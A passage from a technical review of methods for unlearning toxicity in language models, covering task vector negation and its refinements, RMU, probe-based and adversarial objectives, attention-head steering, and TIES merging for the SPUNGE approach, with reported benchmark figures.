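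Zhang and colleagues also detoxified Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model with an adapter for following instructions. They subtracted a toxic adapter from the instruction adapter, so the resulting adapter steers the model toward following instructions and away from toxicity.

### What else a toxic task vector contains

A model fine-tuned on hateful comments learns their grammar, vocabulary and topics as well as their toxicity, and the task vector contains all of these changes. Subtracting the vector therefore removes some ordinary language skill along with the toxicity.

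*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked for this damage in individual parameters. It used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. Of the 30 parameters that subtraction changed most, more than half moved in a direction that also made the model worse on the fictional authors it was supposed to remember.

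Lowering λ limits the damage but also weakens the unlearning. Better methods have to treat parts of the task vector differently. An early attempt, *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), trains one adapter on good examples and another on bad ones. It estimates general ability from the sum of the two, removes that from the bad adapter, and subtracts only the remainder from the model. This relies on the strong assumption that adding two opposed adapters isolates what they have in common. Later methods look for the common part in other ways. Most of them could serve as U in SPUNGE, because they also take a base model and a forget set and return an edited model of the same shape.

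### Weighting each parameter

*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) defines the target of subtraction as a model trained on the same pretraining data without the toxic part. It shows that plain subtraction misses this target because of a gradient mismatch. The toxic task vector reflects gradients at the fine-tuned model, but the correct adjustment depends on gradients at the target model, which is unavailable.

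They estimate the missing gradients with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. This leads to a corrected subtraction:

θ_new = θ_base − λ · H̄⁻¹(H_0 + H_t) · τ

H_t is the Hessian for the toxic text, and H̄ is the Hessian for the rest of the training data. H_0 describes how strongly fine-tuning holds each parameter near its original value. A full Hessian for a model with 117 million parameters would have more than 10^16 entries, so Daheim and colleagues approximate each Hessian with one number per parameter, written h_t, h̄ or h_0, based on squared gradients. The formula then multiplies each entry of τ by (h_0 + h_t)/h̄. If h_0 and h̄ come from the same general text, the multiplier is about 1 + h_t/h̄. It is close to 1 for a parameter that matters mostly to general text and much larger for one that matters mostly to toxic text.

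The correction reduced toxicity only slightly more than plain subtraction did. Daheim and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a stricter threshold, counting a text as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.2. In the smallest GPT-2, plain subtraction reduced toxic output from 15.4% to 13.1%, and the corrected version reduced it to 12.8%. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate fell from 16.6% to 14.5% with plain subtraction and to 14.0% with the correction.

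The correction helped fluency more, but only in the small model. Plain subtraction raised that model's perplexity from 24.9 to 30.3, while the corrected version raised it to 26.9. Part of this advantage may come from using the same collection of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103, both to estimate which parameters matter for general text and to measure perplexity. Plain subtraction was also a weak baseline here, since Ilharco and colleagues had raised the same model's perplexity by only 0.1 with a λ chosen to protect fluency.

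The method of Cai and colleagues is simpler and only ever shrinks the subtraction. They compute the gradient of the loss once on the forget set and once on the retain set. If these are g_f and g_r for some parameter, they multiply its entry in the task vector by

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

A parameter with gradients of 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set gets a weight of 0.75. A parameter with those values swapped gets 0.25. A second version squares the gradients first, which moves the two weights further apart, to 0.9 and 0.1.

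Cai and colleagues tested a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU and averaged the results over requests to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Plain subtraction gave a utility score of 0.495, compared with 0.596 for a model trained only on the authors to be kept. The two weighted versions scored 0.556 and 0.562. They could also reproduce more of the retained text, scoring 0.376 and 0.414 on that measure, compared with 0.207 for plain subtraction and 0.737 before unlearning. Weighting made forgetting only slightly weaker.

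A single well-chosen λ also did reasonably well in these tests, but the results depended heavily on the choice. The weights therefore seem to make the method both more precise and less sensitive to tuning. They take little compute, since calculating them from a fifth of the data gave nearly the same results as using all of it. The main experiments cover facts about authors and news articles and don't measure toxicity, which may be harder to assign to particular parameters than facts that a model learned in one recent round of fine-tuning.

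### Removing what unrelated task vectors share

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the toxic task vector with vectors unrelated to toxicity. The directions that the toxic vector shares with a vector for physics texts presumably concern language in general, so the method removes them before subtracting the toxic vector.

In each layer, a task vector is a matrix, and its columns span the directions in which it can change the layer's output. A projection matrix P leaves vectors in those directions unchanged and shrinks all others. Damirchi and colleagues multiply the projection matrices of several task vectors together and look for directions that come through almost intact, with an eigenvalue above 0.85 (an eigenvalue of 1 would mean no change at all). They call these directions shared and split the toxic vector accordingly:

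τ_unique = τ − P_shared τ

They then subtract a multiple of τ_unique from the base model.

For Llama 2 7B, they made one toxic vector from ToxiGen and another from RealToxicityPrompts, and compared each with seven fine-tuned versions of the model published by others, including ones trained on physics, Roman history and general instructions. On ToxiGen, the toxicity score fell from 79.1 to 73.1 with plain subtraction and to 32.1 when they subtracted only the unique part. On RealToxicityPrompts, it fell from 51.4 to 17.3 and 5.9, respectively.

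Subtracting only the unique part also reduced general ability less than plain subtraction did. The average over four benchmarks fell from 35.9 for the base model to 34.2 or 34.7, depending on the toxic dataset, compared with 31.5 after plain subtraction. Model Surgery, an earlier method that edits selected rows of the weight matrices, did about equally well overall. It scored 39.9 on ToxiGen, 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and 34.9 on the benchmarks, but it needs access to the model's activations.

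Damirchi and colleagues describe the ToxiGen result as 47% less toxicity, but this is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 59%. Their scores can't be compared with those of Kadhe and colleagues, who measured a toxicity rate of only 15.95% on ToxiGen for the same base model.

The choice of comparison vectors matters a great deal. With all seven, the researchers could subtract strongly before general ability declined, and they tested λ up to about 5. With only two, general ability fell fastest. For SPUNGE, the vectors for other types of toxicity would make a poor comparison set. Vectors for texts against women and texts against Muslims probably share hostility as well as grammar, so the method would preserve the hostility along with the grammar.

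### Forget data from the model itself

Another way to get a cleaner task vector is to change the fine-tuning text. Comments written by people contain names, opinions and phrases that the model would not have produced, and fine-tuning teaches it these along with the toxicity. In *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own forget set instead, so that the toxic text ideally differs from its usual output in little except toxicity.

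They search for instructions that make the model produce toxic text, scoring each candidate for toxicity and variety so that the model doesn't keep repeating the same insult. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and opening lines from RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments, this yielded 89,497 texts. They then subtract a toxic adapter from the model. To repair the damage, they train a new adapter on a retain set, starting from the damaged model, and add it. Next, they train a second toxic adapter on the repaired model and subtract that too.

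They report toxicity on hard prompts as the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts:

| Step | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Subtract 3 × the first toxic adapter | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Add 0.3 × the retain adapter | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Subtract 0.2 × the second toxic adapter | 0.305 | 7.55 |

The first subtraction produced most of the reduction in toxicity. The repair restored fluency but brought back some toxicity, and the last step removed it again but lowered fluency somewhat. The full sequence was only slightly better than a single subtraction, with toxicity of 0.305 instead of 0.342 and perplexity of 7.55 instead of 7.81.

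The source of the training text made a larger difference. When Xie and colleagues adjusted λ to reach similar toxicity scores, a single adapter trained on the original RealToxicityPrompts texts gave a perplexity of 10.40, and one trained on the model's own continuations gave 7.81. But their figures for the first adapter are not entirely consistent, because its toxicity score is 0.325 in this test and 0.448 in the main comparison, at almost the same perplexity.

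In the main comparison, the method from *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* had a toxicity score of 0.445 and a perplexity of 7.86. It matched plain LoRA subtraction on toxicity and damaged the model far less, although Xie and colleagues call it unstable across their tasks. DPO and RMU hardly reduced toxicity, with scores of 0.687 and 0.701.

The share of toxic results on hard prompts was 36.5% for the base model, 8.7% after plain LoRA subtraction and 4.8% after the full sequence. All the published rates are multiples of 1/104, which suggests a test with 104 cases. If so, 8.7% and 4.8% correspond to nine and five cases.

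Xie and colleagues compared the eight main directions of the toxic and retain adapters in each layer and found an average similarity of 0.048. Identical sets of directions would score about 0.35 on their formula, so the overlap is small, which seems to contradict the idea that toxic task vectors contain general skill. But subtracting the toxic adapter made the model less fluent, and adding the retain adapter made it more toxic. Two changes to the weights can point in different directions and still alter the same outputs. Also, a retain adapter contains changes that improve a model on ordinary text, and these don't necessarily show where its existing skill lies.

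### Learning the forget component from activations

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) does not use a toxic copy. Its method, Unmerge, starts from a model that has learned wanted and unwanted material together. It treats the total change in the weights since the start of training, τ_m, as if it came from merging two task vectors, and tries to recover the one that belongs to the forget set, τ_F.

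It does so separately for each layer. One pass over the forget and retain sets records the activations that enter the layer, and from these the method extracts a few main directions for each set. Let P_F and P_R be the projections onto the forget and retain directions. Unmerge then looks for the τ_F that minimises

‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + a‖τ_F P_R‖² + b‖τ_F‖²

and subtracts λτ_F from the trained weights. The first term is small if the remaining weight change has little effect on forget inputs. The second is small if the subtraction has little effect on retain inputs, and the third keeps the subtraction small overall. The constants a and b set the balance.

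This problem has a single solution, which a formula gives directly, so it can't run out of control as gradient ascent does. Along each forget direction, the solution subtracts a fraction

1 / (1 + b + aσ²)

of the weight change, where σ measures how far that direction overlaps with the retain directions. With a = 4 and b = 0, Unmerge subtracts everything along a direction that only the forget set uses (σ = 0), half at σ = 0.5, and a fifth along a direction that the retain set fully shares (σ = 1). Plain subtraction makes no such distinction. In practice, Tang and colleagues take 100 optimisation steps towards the solution and stop there, which takes less than a second.

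Most of the experiments remove groups of classes, such as all trees, from image classifiers. They use the same score as Zhao and colleagues, on which 1 is a perfect match with a retrained model. On the CIFAR-100 image set, starting from a pretrained network, plain subtraction scored 0.858 on average and the best version of Unmerge scored 0.985. Across all tasks, the gap was between 0.12 and 0.24. Without the second term, which protects the retain set, Unmerge lost nearly all of its advantage over simply projecting out the forget directions. This is good evidence that subtraction is harmful because of overlap with retained material, at least in image models.

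The overlap also differed by layer, from between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers, which detect generic edges and textures, to between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block. Leaving the first 35 of 40 convolutional layers unchanged preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on other images by 2 to 5 points.

Unmerge measures overlap before it changes any weights, so an engineer can find out in advance that a request won't work. Tang and colleagues combine the overlaps into a separability score, which indicates whether the examples in the forget set share something that distinguishes them from the retain set. They tested this on requests to forget only some of the tree images and report a score of 0.17. For a random selection of images, Unmerge changed almost nothing. For half of the images in each tree class, it reduced accuracy on both halves alike, since the two halves show the same kinds of tree.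 Affecting similar examples outside the forget set would be a failure for a privacy request, but removing toxicity requires it.

The evidence for language models is preliminary. On TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, Unmerge scored 0.13 for forget quality, a statistical measure of how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. Its utility was 0.630, against 0.650 for that reference model. RMU's results were similar, at 0.09 for forget quality and 0.633 for utility.

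Tang and colleagues did not test toxicity, which may be harder to separate than trees. A toxic ToxiGen statement and a benign one about the same group share their subject, style and much of their vocabulary, so their activations may overlap heavily. Toxicity learned in pretraining adds another complication because there is no convenient starting model from which to measure τ_m. For networks trained from scratch, Tang and colleagues set the starting weights to zero and treated the whole model as the task vector, but they tried this only with image classifiers.

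## Unlearning a subset by changing internal activations

RMU, the other unlearning method that Kadhe and colleagues tried, trains the model until its activations on toxic text are close to a set target. Unlike task vector negation, which changes the weights without using these activations, RMU doesn't require a toxic copy of the model or any subtraction.

They used RMU on Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. For every token in the text, each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore has 20 activations at each layer. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer before, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes on the result. The later layers receive no other information about the text, so a change to the activations at layer 7 affects everything that follows.

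### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both RMU and the test of hazardous knowledge. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed the model's activations towards those of a beginner. It found the direction by subtracting the activations for the prompt "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic. RMU uses a random direction instead, and this works about as well. CUT reduced Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Kadhe and colleagues measured a fall from 63.6% to 31.3% with RMU, where guessing gives 25%. The method therefore seems to work by disrupting the activations, without needing a meaningful direction.

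RMU starts with two copies of the base model, one to train and one that stays unchanged for comparison. Let a(t) be the trained copy's activation for token t at a chosen layer, and a_base(t) the unchanged copy's activation for the same token. The training objective has two parts, each averaged over tokens:

L_forget = average over toxic text of ‖a(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖a(t) − a_base(t)‖²

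L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The program makes u by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the 4,096 entries and scaling the vector to length 1. The vector stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text.

The target c·u is the same for every toxic token. If training reached it exactly, all tokens in a toxic text would have identical activations at the chosen layer, and the later layers could not tell them apart. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that pushing activations towards a random vector makes the model less confident about the next token, so it produces wrong or nonsensical text.

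The retain loss starts at zero because the two copies are identical at first. It stays small, which is why α can be very large. At α = 1200, a retain loss of 0.01 adds 12 to the total.

For Zephyr, Kadhe and colleagues reused the settings from the work on hazardous knowledge: c = 6.5, α = 1200, a learning rate of 0.00005, the loss at layer 7, and updates only to layers 5, 6 and 7. Training so few layers saves memory. It also makes an RMU task vector zero in the other 29 layers, so all five SPUNGE runs change only the same three layers.

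They also report a batch size of 150. With at most about 690 statements per group, one pass over a subset would take five updates or fewer, which may explain why the separate runs made a second pass. The threshold for stopping early was a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the new and the original activations, so a run can end well before the activations reach c·u.

These settings don't transfer easily. Kadhe and colleagues could not get satisfactory results with RMU on Llama 2 7B, for which no published settings existed, and they report only TVN for that model. Dang and colleagues found RMU less effective when applied to the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, works at most layers. It makes the target longer for tokens whose original activation is longer.

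Unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model the hazardous material again. The experiments therefore used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. After unlearning, Zephyr kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science but became much less accurate on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set.

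For toxicity, the closest harmless material is ordinary text about the targeted groups. A retain set of encyclopedia articles gives RMU few examples for learning to distinguish a hateful sentence about Muslims from any other sentence about Muslims. Kadhe and colleagues do not specify their retain set for toxicity, and none of their ten benchmarks tests whether unlearning damages the model's handling of ordinary text about these groups.

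### Random targets that mostly agree

In SPUNGE's published algorithm, every RMU run draws its own random direction u. This looks like a problem for the merge, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Five runs would therefore push the activations in five unrelated directions.

But the entries of u are never negative, and this makes any two such vectors similar. Let x and y be the vectors before scaling, each with d entries drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Their cosine similarity is

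cos(x, y) = Σ x_i y_i / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

The average of a uniform entry is 1/2, and x and y are independent, so the average of x_i y_i is 1/4 and the sum in the numerator is close to d/4. The average of x_i² is 1/3, so each length is close to √(d/3) and the denominator is close to d/3. This gives

cos(x, y) ≈ (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

With 4,096 entries, the result is nearly always within about 0.015 of 0.75. All such vectors point partly in the direction in which every entry is equal.

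The average of five RMU targets is therefore about 89% as long as a single target. If the five directions were at right angles, it would be only 45% as long. A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) comes close to the right-angle case because it draws its random vector from a normal distribution, in which positive and negative entries are equally likely.

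The pushes are even more alike than the targets. Training has to move an activation from a to c·u, so the push is c·u − a, and the −a part is the same in every run for a given token. If a is as long as the target and perpendicular to both random vectors, the similarity between the two pushes is (0.75 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.875.

However, a merge combines weights, and similar pushes don't guarantee similar weight changes. If a matrix's output goes straight into the layer 7 activation, a plain gradient step on one token changes the matrix by the product of the push and the matrix's input for that token. The similarity between two such changes is therefore the similarity of the pushes multiplied by the similarity of the inputs. For example, if the pushes have a similarity of 0.875 and the inputs 0.4, the weight changes have a similarity of 0.35. Texts against different groups have much in common,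 so their inputs probably have positive similarities, and the weight changes should then agree more often than they conflict.

Kadhe and colleagues don't report how similar their RMU task vectors were. If the reasoning is right, TIES has fewer sign conflicts to resolve with RMU than one would expect from five independent random targets. An engineer could reduce the conflicts further, without extra computation, by drawing u once and using it in every run.

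### A separate toxicity direction at each layer

Kadhe and colleagues used RMU for both toxicity and hazardous knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the two need different training objectives. They cite earlier research in which factual recall depended on particular tokens, such as the subject of a sentence, at particular layers, while toxic output arose mainly in later layers. Their RMU-like objective for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

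The new objective relies on probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. For each chosen layer i, Atil and colleagues trained a probe on the base model to tell toxic from non-toxic text by the activation of the last token. The probe's weights form a vector v_i, which serves as the toxicity direction at that layer. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over toxic texts of Σ_i (a_i · v_i)²

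where a_i is the last token's activation at layer i. The product a_i · v_i is zero when the activation is at right angles to the toxicity direction. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the toxicity direction is (1, 0), the product is 3 and the loss is 9. Changing the activation to (0, 4) reduces the loss to zero and leaves the second number alone.

This loss is much less restrictive than RMU's, which specifies all 4,096 numbers of an activation. It restricts only a single component at each layer, so the rest can still represent the topic and grammar of the text.

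Atil and colleagues applied the loss at nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, because the toxicity direction changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Directions from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, and those from late layers were more alike than those from early layers.

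A similarity of 0.4 means the directions are related, since two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would rarely have a similarity above 0.05. But one direction can't replace another, because removing a direction that has a similarity of 0.4 with the right one removes only 0.4², or 16%, of the right one's squared length.

Tests with fewer layers support the choice. Applying the loss at one or two layers of Llama left toxicity close to the base model's level. Three or more layers worked better on average, though which layers were used mattered almost as much as how many.

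To compare methods, Atil and colleagues combined toxicity and general ability into one score:

S = (1 − toxicity) · (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The second factor is 0 for a model that guesses on MMLU's four-option questions and 1 for a perfect one. The toxicity scores for the four models were:

| Model | Base model | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Nine-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
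| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

RMU never improved on the base model, so its losses on MMLU offset any gains on toxicity. The nine-layer loss scored best on every model, but only Llama improved by more than 0.03. Llama is also the model on which Atil and colleagues studied the choice of layers.

They don't say whether the 6–24% reduction is relative or in percentage points, but the scores suggest percentage points. For a relative reduction of 24% to raise Llama's score from 0.34 to 0.43, the base model would need toxicity above 0.5 and MMLU accuracy of about 79%, an accuracy too high for a Llama model of this size.

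The balance between forgetting and retaining also varied widely. Atil and colleagues let the training procedure adjust α, which ended at 43 for Llama, 78 for Mistral, 5.7 for Qwen and 0.41 for Olmo. This nearly 200-fold difference between models of similar size helps explain why Kadhe and colleagues had trouble moving RMU from Zephyr to Llama 2 7B.

The nine-layer loss changes the weights through fine-tuning, so it produces a task vector and could replace RMU in SPUNGE. Each run could use probes trained on its own type of toxicity. The fixed directions would then depend on the texts, and similar types of toxicity would presumably produce similar weight changes.

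### Why RMU worked in one study and not in the other

On Zephyr, RMU without splitting reduced the toxicity rate from 20.48% to 14.61%. That is 5.9 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 29%, and about twice the fall that Atil and colleagues saw. It also cost little, since perplexity rose only from 7.62 to 8.05 and the benchmark average went from 65.7 to 65.9. The two studies differ in almost every part of the set-up:

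| | Kadhe and colleagues | Atil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B |
| Forget set | ToxiGen statements | Toxic sentences from ParaDetox |
| Prompts | ToxiGen test statements | Hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts |
| Classifier | RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ToxiGen | BERT model trained on the TRuST dataset |

The published RMU settings were made for Zephyr, so the method may have been badly tuned for other models. In the tests by Atil and colleagues, RMU hardly worked on three of the four models even for removing hazardous knowledge, its original purpose. The combined score for hazardous knowledge stayed at 0.29 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen, and rose from 0.27 to 0.28 for Olmo. RMU's failure on toxicity in these three models is therefore weak evidence about toxicity itself.

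The Mistral results are more informative. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and RMU did work on Mistral for hazardous knowledge, raising the score from 0.28 to 0.40, while the toxicity score fell from 0.32 to 0.31. This is the paper's best support for the view that toxicity needs a different objective, but it comes from one model.

Kadhe and colleagues took both their forget set and their prompts from ToxiGen, so the prompts closely resembled the text on which RMU had trained the model to disrupt its activations. RMU takes effect while the model processes the prompt, and a familiar kind of prompt may be enough to trigger the disruption. Atil and colleagues took their forget set from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences paired with human-written polite versions, and their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so unlearning had to carry over from one kind of text to another.

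A classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen should be good at recognising the implicit toxicity that ToxiGen prompts elicit. Atil and colleagues chose their classifier because it generalised better than the alternatives. The two classifiers could label the same completions differently.

A plausible explanation is that RMU can reduce toxicity on text similar to its forget set, but that this effect transferred poorly in the tests by Atil and colleagues. To measure how much each difference matters, one could run RMU on Zephyr with ToxiGen as the forget set and test it with both sets of prompts and both classifiers.

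The broader claim also needs the reverse test. Atil and colleagues tried a knowledge objective on toxicity but don't report trying their toxicity objective on hazardous knowledge. If it did well there too, it would simply be a better objective for both.

### Making toxic text look benign to the later computation

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' method, representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO), pushes toxic activations towards those of harmless text, rather than towards a meaningless vector as RMU does. Each of its 24,576 training examples has a prompt from Wikipedia, a harmless continuation and a toxic one. The model generated the harmless continuation normally and the toxic one while the researchers steered its activations with a toxicity probe. Because both continuations follow the same prompt, they differ less in topic than toxic and harmless texts from separate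 sources.

REPO attaches a small network, the discriminator, to the model's last layer. For each token, the discriminator receives the activation and estimates whether it came from a toxic or a harmless continuation. Training improves the discriminator and at the same time changes the language model to make the discriminator fail. It does this by reversing the sign of the gradient where it passes from the discriminator into the language model. The language model minimises

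α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_disc

where L_disc is the discriminator's error. L_retain measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text differ from those of the base model, and prevents it from making all text alike by making all of it useless.

The method changes the activations in the last layer because the model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from them. If a toxic continuation has the same activations as a harmless one, the model gives the same next-token probabilities after both, so it is no more likely to continue in a toxic way after the toxic one.

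Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO on 1,199 hard openings from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the Perspective API scores of the output:

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 |

REPO reduced toxicity far more than RMU did but only slightly more than DPO, which learns from the same kind of pairs. REPO's main intended advantage is resistance to attempts to bring the toxicity back. General ability held up, with Gemma's MMLU accuracy at 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after.

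RMU's reductions in this table are larger than those Atil and colleagues found, but RMU also made GPT-2 Small's output on toxic prompts largely unintelligible, with a perplexity of 2,080 compared with 18 for the base model. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues set c to 500 for GPT-2, while Kadhe and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr. The two values aren't directly comparable because activations differ in size between models, but a target that is too long could cause this kind of damage. Kadhe and colleagues seem to have avoided it, since Zephyr's perplexity was 8.05.

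In further tests on GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. Training only on the harmless continuations reduced the toxicity score to 0.445 and raised perplexity to 45.8. SURE, an older erasure method designed for image classifiers, reached 0.375 with a perplexity of 34.0. When REPO's discriminator received averages over several tokens instead of single tokens, the changes spread to harmless words nearby and the results got worse.

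REPO does leave a weight change that could be merged. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters and used LoRA for Gemma, and the finished model doesn't need the discriminator. A user of SPUNGE could run REPO once for each type of toxicity, but each would need its own pairs, and ToxiGen's statements don't come in pairs. Merging might also be harder than with RMU. REPO changed GPT-2's weights substantially more than DPO did, especially from the middle layers onwards, so the changes from separate runs could interfere with one another more.

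### Changing selected attention heads

CausalDetox, a method by Wang and colleagues, acts on a smaller part of the model. It searches for the few attention heads that cause toxic output. Attention heads gather information from earlier tokens and pass it on as vectors. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

A head can help predict toxicity without causing it, for example because it responds to a topic that often attracts abuse. Wang and colleagues therefore rank heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that an outcome would occur with a given feature but not without it. They can't observe both cases for the same text, so they calculate a lower bound from a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's output. The model also takes a 32-number summary of all the heads' activations as input, which is meant to account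 for topic and style.

To check the ranking, they switched off the 36 top-ranked heads in Llama 3 8B. The average toxicity score on their ToxiGen-based test fell from 0.250 to 0.209, and perplexity rose from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off the 36 heads whose outputs best predicted toxicity lowered the score only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5. The ranking thus seems to find heads that contribute to toxic output rather than merely predict it.

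There are two ways to use the selected heads. The first is steering, which leaves the weights alone and shifts each head's output z while the model generates text:

z_new = z + s·σ·v

Here v is the average difference between the head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is the spread of its outputs along that direction, and s sets the strength. With 36 heads and s = 5, the toxicity score fell from 0.250 to 0.183. Choosing heads by prediction accuracy gave 0.208. A local version, which recalculates v for each prompt from the 256 most similar examples, reached 0.173.

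Two of the researchers also rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced each output. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184. But steering doubled the time per prompt, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds, and reduced accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

Steering doesn't produce a task vector. But its global version adds the same vector at every token, so an engineer could calculate its effect on the layer's output once and store it as a constant. Constants for different types of toxicity could then be averaged like other parameters. This wouldn't work for the local version, where the shift depends on the prompt.

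The second way is fine-tuning, which changes the weights of the selected heads and so does leave a task vector. With 18 heads, fine-tuning without steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.220, and perplexity fell slightly, from 13.0 to 12.6. With 36 heads, the score was 0.231, and adding steering lowered it to 0.169. The improvement from fine-tuning alone is modest, and chance could account for much of it, because the base model's score has a reported spread of 0.034.

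It is also unclear why this fine-tuning should reduce toxicity. Its objective makes the selected heads more necessary and sufficient for toxicity, and plots of one head show toxic and non-toxic text further apart afterwards. REPO is designed to do the opposite, making activations for the two indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues describe the result as unlearning, but separating toxicity more cleanly should mainly help with steering, which produced most of the reduction.

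The small number of heads would be an advantage in a merge. If different types of toxicity depended on different heads, their task vectors would hardly overlap and would have few sign conflicts. If they shared the same heads, all the conflicts would be in 18 of the model's 1,024 heads, where an engineer could at least examine them one by one.

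## Merging the unlearned models with TIES

SPUNGE then combines the task vectors from the separate runs, τ_1 to τ_n, into one change to the base model. The main toxicity experiment has five task vectors, and the experiments on implicit and explicit toxicity and on hazardous knowledge have two each.

### What plain averaging loses

The simplest merge adds the vectors and divides by their number:

τ_avg = (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n) / n

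Averaging shrinks any change that appears in only one model. If unlearning insults against Muslims lowers a parameter by 0.5 and the other four runs leave it alone, the average lowers it by only 0.1. Averaging also cancels changes of opposite sign, which are called a sign conflict. If one run raises a parameter by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the average is zero and the merged model has neither change. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), a paper on merging LoRA adapters, calls opposite signs at the same position a parameter conflict.

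How much averaging loses overall depends on how similar the vectors are. If all n have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c, the average keeps a fraction

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of each model's change, measured along that change's own direction. For five vectors, this is 20% if they are at right angles, 48% if c is 0.35, and 100% if they are identical. Averaging would therefore do little harm if every type of toxicity required nearly the same change.

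Adding the vectors without dividing would keep a change made by only one model at full size, but it would multiply changes that several models share. If all five models lower a parameter by 0.5, the sum lowers it by 2.5, and changes that large can ruin a model's general ability. TIES avoids both problems by averaging each parameter's changes only over the models that changed it substantially in the same direction.

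### The procedure

Yadav, Tam and colleagues introduced the method in *TIES-Merging* (2023). The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Let τ_t(p) be the change that model t makes to parameter p. Trimming keeps the k% of each model's changes that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero:

τ̂_t(p) = τ_t(p) if |τ_t(p)| is in the top k% for model t, otherwise 0

Next, TIES elects one sign for each parameter by adding up the trimmed changes and taking the sign of the sum:

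s(p) = sign( τ̂_1(p) + τ̂_2(p) + … + τ̂_n(p) )

A large change therefore counts for more than a small one. TIES then averages only the changes that have the elected sign. If A(p) is the set of models whose trimmed change has the sign s(p), and |A(p)| is the number of models in it, the merged change is

τ_merged(p) = (1 / |A(p)|) · Σ_{t in A(p)} τ̂_t(p)

This average is called the disjoint mean. Models with the opposite sign don't enter it, and neither do models whose change fell to zero in the trim, so they don't dilute the result. If no model has a change left at p, the merged change is zero. A constant λ then sets the overall strength:

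θ_merged = θ_base + λ · τ_merged

This λ scales the merged change, whereas the λ in TVN scales the subtraction in each separate run. Kadhe and colleagues set the TVN λ to 1 but don't report the k and λ they used for TIES.

As an example, take three models that change five parameters, and let the trim keep the three largest changes in each, so that k = 60%:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
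| Model 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Model 1, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Model 2, trimmed | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
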